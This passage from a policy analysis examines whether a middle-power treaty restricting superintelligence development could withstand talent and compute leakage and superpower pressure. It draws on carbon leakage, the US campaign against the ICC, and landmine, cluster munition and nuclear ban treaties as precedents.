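Branger and Quirion combined 310 estimates from 25 studies. Leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, so when members cut 100 tonnes of emissions, outsiders emitted about 14 tonnes more on average. These numbers come mainly from economic models, and Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, call the rate significantly uncertain. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a more recent review, also found that estimates varied widely, with lower rates where a larger share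 of the world's emissions was covered.

There are good reasons to expect a higher leakage rate for AI than for carbon. Much of a country's carbon comes from cars, homes and power stations, which can't easily move abroad, whereas a training run can take place anywhere with enough chips and electricity. When some countries use less oil, its price falls and others use more. The chip market could have a similar but stronger effect, because buyers are already queuing for chips. A coalition without the United States and China would also cover only a small part of frontier development.

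The usual remedy for carbon leakage is a border charge, which makes importers pay roughly what a domestic producer would have paid for the same emissions. In the studies that Branger and Quirion combined, such charges lowered the leakage rate by about six percentage points, other things being equal. The charges apply to traded goods and do little about fuel prices. They also affect members' finances. Clausing et al. (2025) simulated carbon taxes on steel and aluminium, first in the EU and Britain and then with China, which dominates both industries. Without border charges, consumers and producers in the taxing countries were worse off in most cases.

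Customs officers would find an AI service harder to inspect than a shipment of steel, because it arrives as data, often inside something else, such as accounting software or an engineering drawing from a consultant in Singapore. Members could block an American company's website and forbid their banks to pay it, and most large firms would comply, but members could do much less about a model that someone had already downloaded. To set a charge, officials would also need to know how a developer had trained its model, and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose such details for several of their largest systems.

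AI is easier to police in one respect, because the hardware for a frontier training run is hard to hide and outsiders can estimate the computation even when the developer doesn't disclose it. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch could trace them through customs records, as 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Members could therefore detect much of the hardware leaving, but they would have more trouble detecting researchers taking ideas to new employers.

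### What MIRI's researchers would do about it

The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a few moving abroad could disproportionately help a project outside the treaty. Members might also secretly send forbidden research abroad, which would destroy trust between them. Companies outside the treaty could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments not to join.

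The proposal's main measure on talent is a "do-not-assist" rule that applies to people and companies wherever they go. Members would make it a crime for their citizens to fund, teach, supervise or carry out banned research in any country, so a Dutch researcher who moved to a forbidden project could face arrest on returning home. Governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to states outside the treaty. Inspectors would interview researchers and work inside selected organisations, and anyone who exposed a secret project could claim asylum. The proposal also includes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire away.

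For companies, it proposes banning imports of AI services from states outside the treaty, so that firms that obeyed the rules would not lose their home market to firms that ignored them. Richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

These measures are meant for a treaty that includes both superpowers, where the outsiders would be a few states that lack chips. Without the superpowers, the outsiders would be the world's two largest employers of AI researchers. The United States would not extradite someone for working at an American company, and a researcher with a good job in California might never need to go home. Stopping researchers from leaving would be worse, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country. It allows exceptions for matters such as national security, but few democracies would want to use them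 to keep researchers from leaving.

Paying people to stay looks more promising. Paying two thousand researchers $500,000 a year would cost $1 billion, about a third of one per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. A group of rich countries could afford that. But that salary would not keep the few people an American company might offer many times as much, and the team worries most about losing them.

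An import ban could also help keep companies at home. If members could not buy American models trained above the ceiling, Mistral and Cohere would face less competition and have a reason to stay and build smaller models. But every other firm in the coalition would have weaker AI, which is the loss that advocates of access warn about.

Members could reduce leakage more simply by setting the ceiling above anything their own developers were training. No existing work would have to stop, and few people would have a reason to leave at once. Countries would give up much less by joining such a treaty, but it would restrain nobody inside the coalition until the members' companies reached the ceiling.

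## Whether members would stay in under pressure

A superpower outside the coalition could approach the members one at a time and give each a reason to leave, rather than confronting them all together.

In an online discussion of the middle-power agreement, a reader objected that the proposal assumes members absorb retaliation together, when the United States can press each of them separately and make it attractive to leave early. A co-author conceded that the first version had not dealt with this and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought members would stay in only if they truly believed in the danger. A superpower could easily buy off a government with shallow motives, but would struggle to tempt one that expected even the best outcome of superintelligence to be permanent American rule and the end of its own state.

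Pressure on a single state can work quickly. In January 2025 Colombia's president refused to let two American military planes carrying deported migrants land. Trump threatened a 25% tariff, and Colombia gave in within a day.

Threats to individual states can also split a large group. In April 2025, states at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, voted 63 to 16 for a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Before the final vote in October, American officials threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Governments then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Greece and Cyprus abstained, breaking with the rest of the EU. No state was yet bound by the charge, so supporters could retreat more easily than members of a treaty in force could.

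### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter in which the State Department told 35 governments to pick a side on AI. All had signed the American statement on AI partnership in June, and some also belonged to Pax Silica. In the draft, as quoted by AsiaOne, officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica declaration was "a commitment", incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The officials did not mention China, but a US official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

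The wording was aimed at WAICO, the AI organisation that Xi launched in July. It would also cover the middle-power agreement, because the agreement's members would stop selling AI hardware to the United States.

Reuters could not find out when officials planned to send the letter. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) described it as still unsent two days later, and it is unclear whether it was ever sent. In September, Radio Azattyq's *Pax Silica или WAICO* mentioned reports that Kazakhstan, the only state in both groups, was under pressure to choose between them.

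By late October, Kazakhstan had not chosen between the American and Chinese AI initiatives. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, counts 25 signatories of Pax Silica, the American initiative, and 29 founders of WAICO, the Chinese one. Kazakhstan's AI minister signed Pax Silica in Washington in June. Three weeks later, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at a conference in Shanghai and spoke second. Kazakhstan later also signed the September call for human control of advanced AI.

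The United States could hurt Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers both use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its government and Firebird, an American developer, also plan a $10 billion data-centre complex with 100,000 processors. Yet on 2 October, seven weeks after the draft became public, Firebird's Kazakh company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre there. The United States would also lose something by expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, because it wants the country's critical minerals.

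This is weak evidence that a member of a binding treaty would stay in under pressure. Pax Silica and the September call are non-binding, and Kazakhstan has not had to refuse either superpower anything important.

China can also attract members with offers. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and 30 states a weather-forecasting system, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026). Indonesia or Nigeria, whose populations the coalition needs to reach its threshold, might find these more useful than anything Finland could provide.

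### What each ally could lose

The United States can press an ally in four main ways: by weakening its promise of protection, raising tariffs, refusing export licences for chips, or cutting off access to AI models, as it did in June 2026. The table compares eight states, using rounded trade figures for 2024.

| State | Goods exports that go to the US | Reliance on American protection | Where pressure might start |
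|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | About 75% | High | Tariffs |
| Japan | About 20% | High, with around 55,000 American troops | Troops and tariffs |
| South Korea | About 19% | High, with about 28,500 American troops | Troops and tariffs |
| Britain | About 16% | Moderate, with its own warheads on American-made missiles | Missiles and intelligence |
| Brazil | About 12% | Low | Tariffs |
| Netherlands | About 5% | Moderate, through NATO | American parts for ASML's machines |
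| United Arab Emirates | Under 5% | Moderate, with an American air base | Chip licences |
| Kazakhstan | Under 5% | Low | Chip licences |

A threat to withdraw troops would weigh heavily on Japan and South Korea, two of the states whose chokepoints the coalition most needs.

In 2019, the Dutch government gave way to American pressure and let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China expire. The Dutch lost some sales by complying, and the request fitted their own worries about China. A government that feared superintelligence would put up more resistance to an American demand to leave a treaty, but American officials would use the same channels.

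Brazil shows that a less dependent state can hold out. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September. In November, with American food prices rising, Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from most of the tariff. Brazil sells more than twice as much to China as to the United States, which made the tariff easier to bear. Brazil would be more vulnerable if both superpowers opposed the treaty.

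### How the United States pressed members of the International Criminal Court

The closest precedent is the American campaign against the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In 1998, 120 states voted for the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute. The United States and China were among the seven that voted against it. President Clinton signed the treaty in 2000 but did not submit it to the Senate, and the Bush administration renounced any obligations under it in May 2002, two months before the court came into existence.

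American officials objected that the International Criminal Court could try US soldiers for crimes committed in a member state, even though the United States had not joined. They asked each government, member or not, to sign a bilateral agreement never to hand an American to the court, but they did not ask members to leave. *The United States' Isolated Struggle against the ICC* (Aguirrezabal Quijera, 2003) explained that the agreements covered officials, soldiers, contractors and ordinary citizens, and did not oblige the United States to investigate them itself.

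The campaign used Article 98 of the Rome Statute, which prevents the court from demanding a suspect if handing that person over would break certain other agreements. American lawyers argued that a new agreement could qualify, so a member could sign one and still claim to be keeping its commitments to both the court and the United States.

From July 2003, Congress barred military aid to members of the International Criminal Court unless they signed agreements not to surrender Americans to it. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court (ICC)* describes exceptions for NATO countries, other major allies, and any other country the president exempted in the national interest. On the day the ban began, the US government listed 50 countries that might lose aid. Lawyers Committee for Human Rights' *U.S. Using Strong-Arm Tactics to Undermine Court* (2003)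 accused American officials of also threatening humanitarian help, including hurricane relief. In late 2004, Congress extended the penalties to some economic aid.

Many governments signed the agreements. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *US Govt. To Cut Military Aid to ICC Supporters* listed 49 in July 2003, beginning with Romania and Israel. By November, 70 had signed, including 50 of the court's roughly 90 members, according to OODA Loop (2003). The Congressional Research Service gives a reported total of 100 by May 2005, though it was unclear how many of the agreements had taken effect.

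That left about 40 members that had not signed by November 2003. Campaigners later counted more than fifty governments, including some non-members, that had publicly refused to sign. The United States cut off military aid to 35 countries in July 2003, including several in the Baltic region and eastern Europe, according to Statewatch's *USA deliberately undermining the International Criminal Court*.

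Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, studied why some governments signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, while others refused. American power and the threat to military aid explained some of the signatures. But many governments that refused spoke of the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping a commitment. Kelley concluded that treaties attract states that would have behaved the same way anyway, but that joining also makes some of them more likely to resist pressure.

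Governments may give noble reasons for decisions they took on other grounds, but some of these governments lost money by refusing, which makes their reasons more believable. Still, the 35 countries together lost only a little under $50 million in military aid in 2003, or about $1.4 million each on average. A Canadian government facing tariffs on three-quarters of its exports would have to value its promises far more highly. The law also exempted NATO members and major allies, so the court's richest supporters, the same countries an AI coalition would depend on, never faced the choice.

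The European Union pressed countries not to sign the American agreements. John Bolton, who ran the American campaign, complained that the EU was forcing an "unfair choice" on countries that wanted to join it. Romania signed an agreement but never ratified it, and Croatia refused to sign and lost aid. Albania, Bosnia and Macedonia, which were further from EU membership, signed. A large reward can therefore offset a threat, but an AI coalition would have nothing as valuable as EU membership to offer.

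The penalties also hurt the United States. American military commanders told Congress that ending training programmes for foreign officers damaged relations with partner countries. The House Armed Services Committee worried that other powers would gain "undue influence" in those countries. Congress ended the ban on training in 2006 and the remaining ban on military aid in 2008. The court's membership meanwhile kept growing, and reached 125 countries by January 2025.

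An AI treaty could suffer the same kind of damage without losing a member. Japan might stay in the coalition but sign a side agreement exempting American companies from its export controls. The coalition's share of world GDP would not change, but it would lose much of its leverage. To prevent this, the treaty would need to expressly forbid side agreements and require members to publish any they signed. Publication matters because a government may hide what it has conceded. According to a press report that Kelley used, Botswana's government admitted signing an agreement with the United States only after days of denials.

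### The campaign against the court since 2025

Trump's second administration has gone much further. In February 2025, Trump ordered sanctions on staff of the International Criminal Court after it issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The State Department added judges and deputy prosecutors to the sanctions list in August. On 13 July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a diplomatic campaign to "dismantle" the court "brick by brick". John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser under President Bush, objected in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The ICC Has Real Flaws* that Rubio offered no other way to try people for the crimes the court handles.

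American officials then asked other governments for support. Keith and Moraitou-Politzi (2026), in *Other Countries Should Not Help Rubio Dismantle the ICC*, saw the request as a chance for those governments to push back. In September, though, a small but growing number of the court's members were saying they would quit, according to PBS News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026).

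The timing suggests that pressure contributed, but governments also have their own quarrels with the court. Hungary, for example, announced its withdrawal in April 2025 while hosting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wanted it to arrest. Members that already want to leave may be the easiest for a superpower to pressure into leaving.

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court as a whole. They bar the court from using American financial services and technology companies and from transacting in dollars, and they give American businesses six months to wind down their dealings with it. In 2025, after earlier sanctions on individuals, the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software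 with an open-source alternative.

An AI treaty would need an inspectorate to count chips and check data centres, and the United States could sanction the inspectors in the same way. If they relied on American cloud services, they might lose their records as well as their email. The members would have to arrange banks, software and computers outside American control before the inspectorate opened. That would be harder for a body that studies AI than for a court.

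### What could hold members together

Whether a member stays under pressure depends roughly on four amounts. Let *T* be the loss that a superpower threatens, *V* the value of the treaty to the member, *S* the support it would get from the others, and *E* the penalty for leaving. The member stays if

V + S + E > T.

Suppose the United States threatens a country with losses of $20 billion, and the country thinks its membership is worth $8 billion. Without help, it leaves. If the other members cover half the loss, the country would still be $2 billion better off leaving, but an exit penalty of $3 billion would keep it in. The coalition can therefore combine several modest remedies, though the superpower can respond by increasing the threatened loss or paying the country's exit penalty.

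Shared compensation has worked on a large scale at least once. When UN sanctions on Iraq in 1990 cut the trade of Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, the United States organised more than $10 billion in aid for them, much of it from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany. An AI coalition would have to raise a similar fund while the United States was threatening the donors.

In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name, and China responded by blocking Lithuanian goods. Taiwan offered a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit, and Lithuania set aside €130 million for affected companies. Lithuania kept the office's name despite the pressure, but it sold very little to China, so its direct losses were small enough to cover.

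The Lithuanian dispute helped produce the EU's anti-coercion instrument, which came into force in December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a political decision on the EU or a member state. The European Commission investigates, normally within four months, and member governments then have about two months to decide by qualified majority whether coercion occurred. If talks fail, the EU can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, or shut foreign companies out of public contracts. No single member can veto the response, so a superpower cannot stop it by winning over Hungary or Cyprus alone.

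The procedure takes much longer than the day it took Colombia to give in. It also does not cover threats to withdraw troops and protects only EU countries. Japan and Canada would have to negotiate a similar arrangement with the EU before any threat was made.

The EU had never used the instrument when a good test came in January 2026. Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had backed Denmark against his demand for Greenland. President Macron called for the EU to use the instrument, and governments discussed tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. Trump dropped his threat after four days. By then share prices had fallen and he had announced an outline deal with NATO's secretary-general, so it is hard to know how much the EU's preparations mattered. None of the eight countries broke with the others. Because the EU sets tariffs for all its members, the United States could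 not have offered the Dutch or the Danes a separate trade deal.

Exit penalties are less tested, because few treaties include them. A heavy penalty for leaving may deter governments from joining. It would also punish a country that a superpower had just threatened, and might push that country closer to the superpower. A milder penalty would take back benefits the coalition had provided, such as compensation already paid or access to shared computers.

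Penalties would be most useful for keeping spare members. Suppose a coalition needs six members, and each has a 95% chance of withstanding a year of pressure, independently of the others. With exactly six members, the chance that the coalition survives the year is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

If the treaty can survive losing one member, its chance of lasting rises to about 96%, provided that a penalty stops members from leaving to free-ride. In practice, members' chances of staying are not independent. If South Korea left, American negotiators would cite its departure when pressing Japan to leave too.

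Long notice periods have a better record. A state that leaves the Rome Statute remains a member for a year after giving notice. Burundi, South Africa and Gambia gave notice in late 2016, but only Burundi left. Gambia cancelled its withdrawal after a new president took office, and South Africa did so after a court in Pretoria ruled that the government could not withdraw without parliament's approval. A year's delay gives voters, judges and other members time to intervene. It also makes a quick surrender less useful to the superpower, which would have to keep up the pressure until the year ended.

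A government can still ignore the notice period. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before the three-month period ended. In 2003 it announced that it needed to wait only one more day to leave. A member of an AI treaty could likewise start selling restricted equipment to the United States during its year of notice, and the other members could do little except impose penalties.

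South Africa's case suggests that members could stop ministers from leaving on their own by putting the treaty into national law. This fits Kelley's finding about the rule of law. The measure would help most in countries with independent courts, but it would do little to keep a member in if its parliament agreed with the superpower.

The proposal is probably right that belief in the danger matters most, because it raises *V* directly and a superpower cannot easily pay a government to stop believing. But governments change their minds when they come to fear something else more, as several European countries did when they left the landmine treaty. Elections can also change a country's position, as in Gambia, where a new president reversed the decision to leave the International Criminal Court. The coalition would therefore need to convince opposition parties as well as ministers, since a superpower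 that failed to sway one government could wait for the next.

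## Weapons treaties made without the great powers

Smaller states have several times made treaties banning weapons that great powers wanted to keep. These treaties show how far a ban can influence countries that never join it, and what members do when a threat comes closer.

### The landmine treaty

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or catches a tripwire, sometimes decades after a war has ended. In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians. Governments first tried to limit mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Russia, China, India and others opposed a ban, so the talks ended in May 1996 with modest restrictions.

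That October, Canada hosted about fifty sympathetic governments in Ottawa. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Only governments that endorsed this goal could participate fully in the negotiations, and they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States came to the final round in Oslo and asked for a nine-year delay and an exception for Korea. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States.

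Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique had fields full of mines and wanted help clearing them. Many other countries had few mines and no plans to lay any. Britain and Germany had large stocks, but their armies could manage without them. In 1996, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

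The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it still seems to have affected some of them. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. By the early 2020s, researchers who monitor the treaty listed only about a dozen producers, and the legal export trade had almost disappeared. The United States has made no new anti-personnel mines since 1997 and is known to have used them only once since the 1991 Gulf War.

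People who study these treaties usually attribute such changes to stigma. When most countries outlaw a weapon, a government that still uses it has to justify itself to voters, journalists and allies. Banks may refuse to lend to the manufacturer, and military officers may prefer a less controversial weapon. These pressures can build without the government's consent. But stigma works best on a government that cares about its reputation and has other weapons it can use instead.

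The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, so stigma was not the only cause of its restraint. That restraint also proved reversible. President Trump relaxed the American rules on mines in 2020, President Biden tightened them in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

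### Why Russia's neighbours left

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, five of the six NATO members that border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. All five had left by late February 2026. In a joint statement, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said that the military threat to NATO's eastern members had grown significantly and that their forces needed every available means of defence. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, also cited the changed security situation. As a treaty member, Finland could not lay mines along its border with Russia, which is about 1,340 kilometres long, even if Russia mined the other side.

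Lithuania's parliament voted 107 to 0 to leave, and Finland's voted 157 to 18. A requirement for parliamentary approval helped keep South Africa in the International Criminal Court, but it would not have stopped either of these countries from leaving.

Norway, the sixth neighbour, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and argued that weakening the stigma against mines would make it easier for warring groups elsewhere to use them again.

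The treaty also makes it hard to leave during a war. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a country that is fighting at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected, but they could not make Ukraine comply.

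About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty, and their promises still protect people. Farmers in Mozambique are safer if their country lays no mines, whether or not Finland lays them.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Israel used large numbers of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in 2006. When the CCW's members again could not agree on a ban, Norway started separate negotiations. In December 2008, 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out, as did Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia.

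The cluster munitions treaty lets members take part in military operations alongside countries that still use the weapons, a concession to America's allies. Campaigners called this a loophole, but it allowed Britain, Canada and Germany to join without giving up joint operations with American forces.

Stigma later affected an American manufacturer too. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop, saying the political climate had made foreign sales hard to approve. Saudi Arabia's use of American cluster bombs in Yemen had caused an outcry, and some investors had already excluded Textron from their portfolios.

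The war in Ukraine showed how little this restrained governments that thought they needed the weapon. Russia used cluster munitions from the beginning of its invasion, and Ukraine used them too. In July 2023, because ordinary shells were running short, the United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells from its old stocks. Britain, Canada and Spain said they opposed such weapons, but the deliveries went ahead.

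In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention. Its government argued that giving up a weapon that Russia used freely would weaken Lithuania's defences. By then it was also preparing to leave the landmine treaty.

### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest precedent for a superintelligence treaty without the superpowers. Its founders went ahead although they expected every nuclear-armed state to stay out. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, according to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They also may not transfer or accept such weapons, or help others do what the treaty forbids.

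Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort to ban nuclear weapons by treaty because they were tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm, as those powers had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the new treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, and a majority of the world's countries had signed or joined it by September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025).

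In October 2020, when the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was a few ratifications short of the fifty it needed to take effect, the Trump administration wrote to governments that had joined, told them they had made a "strategic error", and urged them to withdraw. None did, and Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification within days. The governments that had joined may have found the letter easy to ignore because it came with no penalty.

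Sweden had more to lose by joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It voted for the treaty in 2017, but Swedish newspapers then reported that the American defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had warned that signing could harm military cooperation. The government decided in 2019 not to sign, and Sweden later joined NATO.

By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 more signatories that had not ratified it (Asagiri, 2026, *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review*). None of these states has nuclear weapons. The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (Norwegian People's Aid, 2026) also counts 33 "umbrella states", which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. None of them has joined the treaty, and they include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Germany. Apart from Taiwan, the countries with the strongest chokepoints in the AI supply chain are therefore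 all outside the nuclear ban.

In the Pacific, dependence on the United States seems to discourage states from joining the treaty, but it does not always prevent them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) lists Micronesia as the only state in Oceania that opposes the treaty and the Marshall Islands as undecided. Both rely on the United States for defence and for much of their public money. The Marshall Islands have not joined even though the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests there. Palau has the same kind of arrangement with the United States but joined in 2018.

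The treaty has attracted countries that had no nuclear weapons, so most members gave up very little by joining. Norwegian People's Aid judged that in 2025, 152 states already behaved as the treaty requires, about twice as many as had joined. It found 43 states whose conduct conflicted with the ban, and none of them had joined. Some members also had a special reason to join. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where nuclear powers once tested their weapons, lead the members' work on helping victims. Kyrgyzstan's foreign minister described signing as a natural continuation of the nuclear-free zone his country had set up with its neighbours.

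The nuclear ban has, however, attracted large developing countries, which the middle-power agreement lacks. Its members include Indonesia, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico and the Philippines, which together have about 940 million people. The September signatories and the rest of the EU would still need about 870 million to reach the agreement's population threshold. Large developing countries will evidently join a treaty that the great powers dislike if they give up little by joining, but they have not shown that they would join one that took away American AI.

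### What the nuclear ban has changed

The number of nuclear warheads available for military use has risen every year since 2017, when governments adopted the ban. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that it rose from 9,272 to 9,745 by early 2026, an increase of about 5%. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals in 2025, and France announced an increase the following March. The treaty neither caused nor prevented this growth, which comes mostly from rivalry between the great powers.

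The ban has had a clearer effect on investors. Mely Caballero-Anthony of RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, argues in *A World Rearmed* (2026) that the treaty has changed the terms of debate and made financial institutions reconsider their part in nuclear weapons production. In January 2018, for example, the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, said it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. Campaigners who track the industry's finances counted 338 institutions with significant investments in 2021 and 260 in early 2025. But the companies work for governments on long contracts, so they can do without investors like ABP.

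China's position on nuclear weapons shows that a state can endorse a norm without acting on it. In his opening remarks at the November summit with Trump and Putin, Xi said that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed", according to campaigners whom Asagiri quotes. China has used such language for years, yet its arsenal has roughly doubled in the past five years. Chinese warnings about superintelligence could also become stronger without changing what Chinese laboratories do.

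As the nuclear danger grew, some American allies moved further from the treaty. Norway sent observers to its meetings in 2022 and 2023 while saying it had no intention of joining, then stayed away in 2025 and 2026. Teige (2026), in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*, reports that Eide, the minister who also defended the stigma against landmines, attributed the 2025 decision to heightened threats and the need for unity in NATO. Norway can defend itself without mines, but it thinks NATO needs nuclear weapons as long as Russia has them.

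Japan has never sent an observer to the treaty's meetings. It stayed away in March 2025 despite domestic pressure to attend that followed the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize for Japanese survivors of the atomic bombings, according to the Arms Control Association. In November 2026 it announced that it would also miss the treaty's first review conference. Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said that a world without nuclear weapons required the involvement of the countries that have them, as reported in News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*. Japan could make the same objection to a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China.

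The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration that rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons and tests, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). They passed the declaration and nine decisions by consensus, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had failed in May, for the third time in a row, to agree on an outcome. A group without the nuclear powers agrees more easily, but partly because it doesn't include the countries that would have to disarm.

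### Latin America's nuclear-free zone

In the 1960s, Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their own region and then asked the nuclear powers for a smaller promise in a separate document.

Latin American governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 that other countries' weapons could make their region a target. Six months later the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico proposed a regional ban on nuclear weapons. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations, and governments signed the treaty in February 1967 at Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City.

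Under an unusual rule, the treaty would take effect only after every state in the region had ratified it and the nuclear powers had accepted their part, but any member could waive these conditions for itself. Mexico and most of the others waived them and accepted the ban immediately. Brazil and Chile ratified but kept the conditions, while Argentina signed without ratifying. The region's more cautious governments could therefore sign or ratify the treaty without delaying the others.

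Brazil and Argentina were the countries most likely to build a bomb, and for years both developed nuclear technology that inspectors could not fully check. They did not fully join the treaty until 1994, after civilian governments had replaced their military rulers and the two countries had begun inspecting each other. Cuba joined in 2002, the last of the region's 33 states to do so.

Nuclear powers that ratified the separate document agreed to respect the zone and never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Britain ratified it in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979. Within twelve years of the treaty's signature, all five had accepted a rule written mostly by countries without nuclear weapons.

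The promise required little of them, since none planned to base nuclear weapons in Latin America by then and they could keep building warheads at home. Compliance has also been hard to check in a crisis. When Britain went to war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, some of its ships sailed south with nuclear depth charges on board. Britain later said it had not broken its commitment.

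Other regions copied the idea, with less success among the nuclear powers. Southeast Asian countries signed a similar treaty in 1995, but three decades later no nuclear power had signed its protocol. RSIS notes that China says it is ready to be the first. Caballero-Anthony sees this as evidence that a regional group can draw in a major power once staying out hurts that power's reputation enough. But China would also gain from signing before the United States, and it has no obvious reason to threaten Malaysia with nuclear weapons.

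### Autonomous weapons

Governments now face the same choice over weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They have discussed such weapons for more than a decade in the CCW, the consensus forum that failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating a protocol on AI weapons, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair part of the November conference, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

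At the conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition for the outcome.

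The procedure gave the objectors their power. The CCW has 128 members, and any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. If each member accepted a given text with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, all 128 would accept it with a probability of

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

A few governments object strongly and most do not, so the text moves towards what those few can tolerate. A diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

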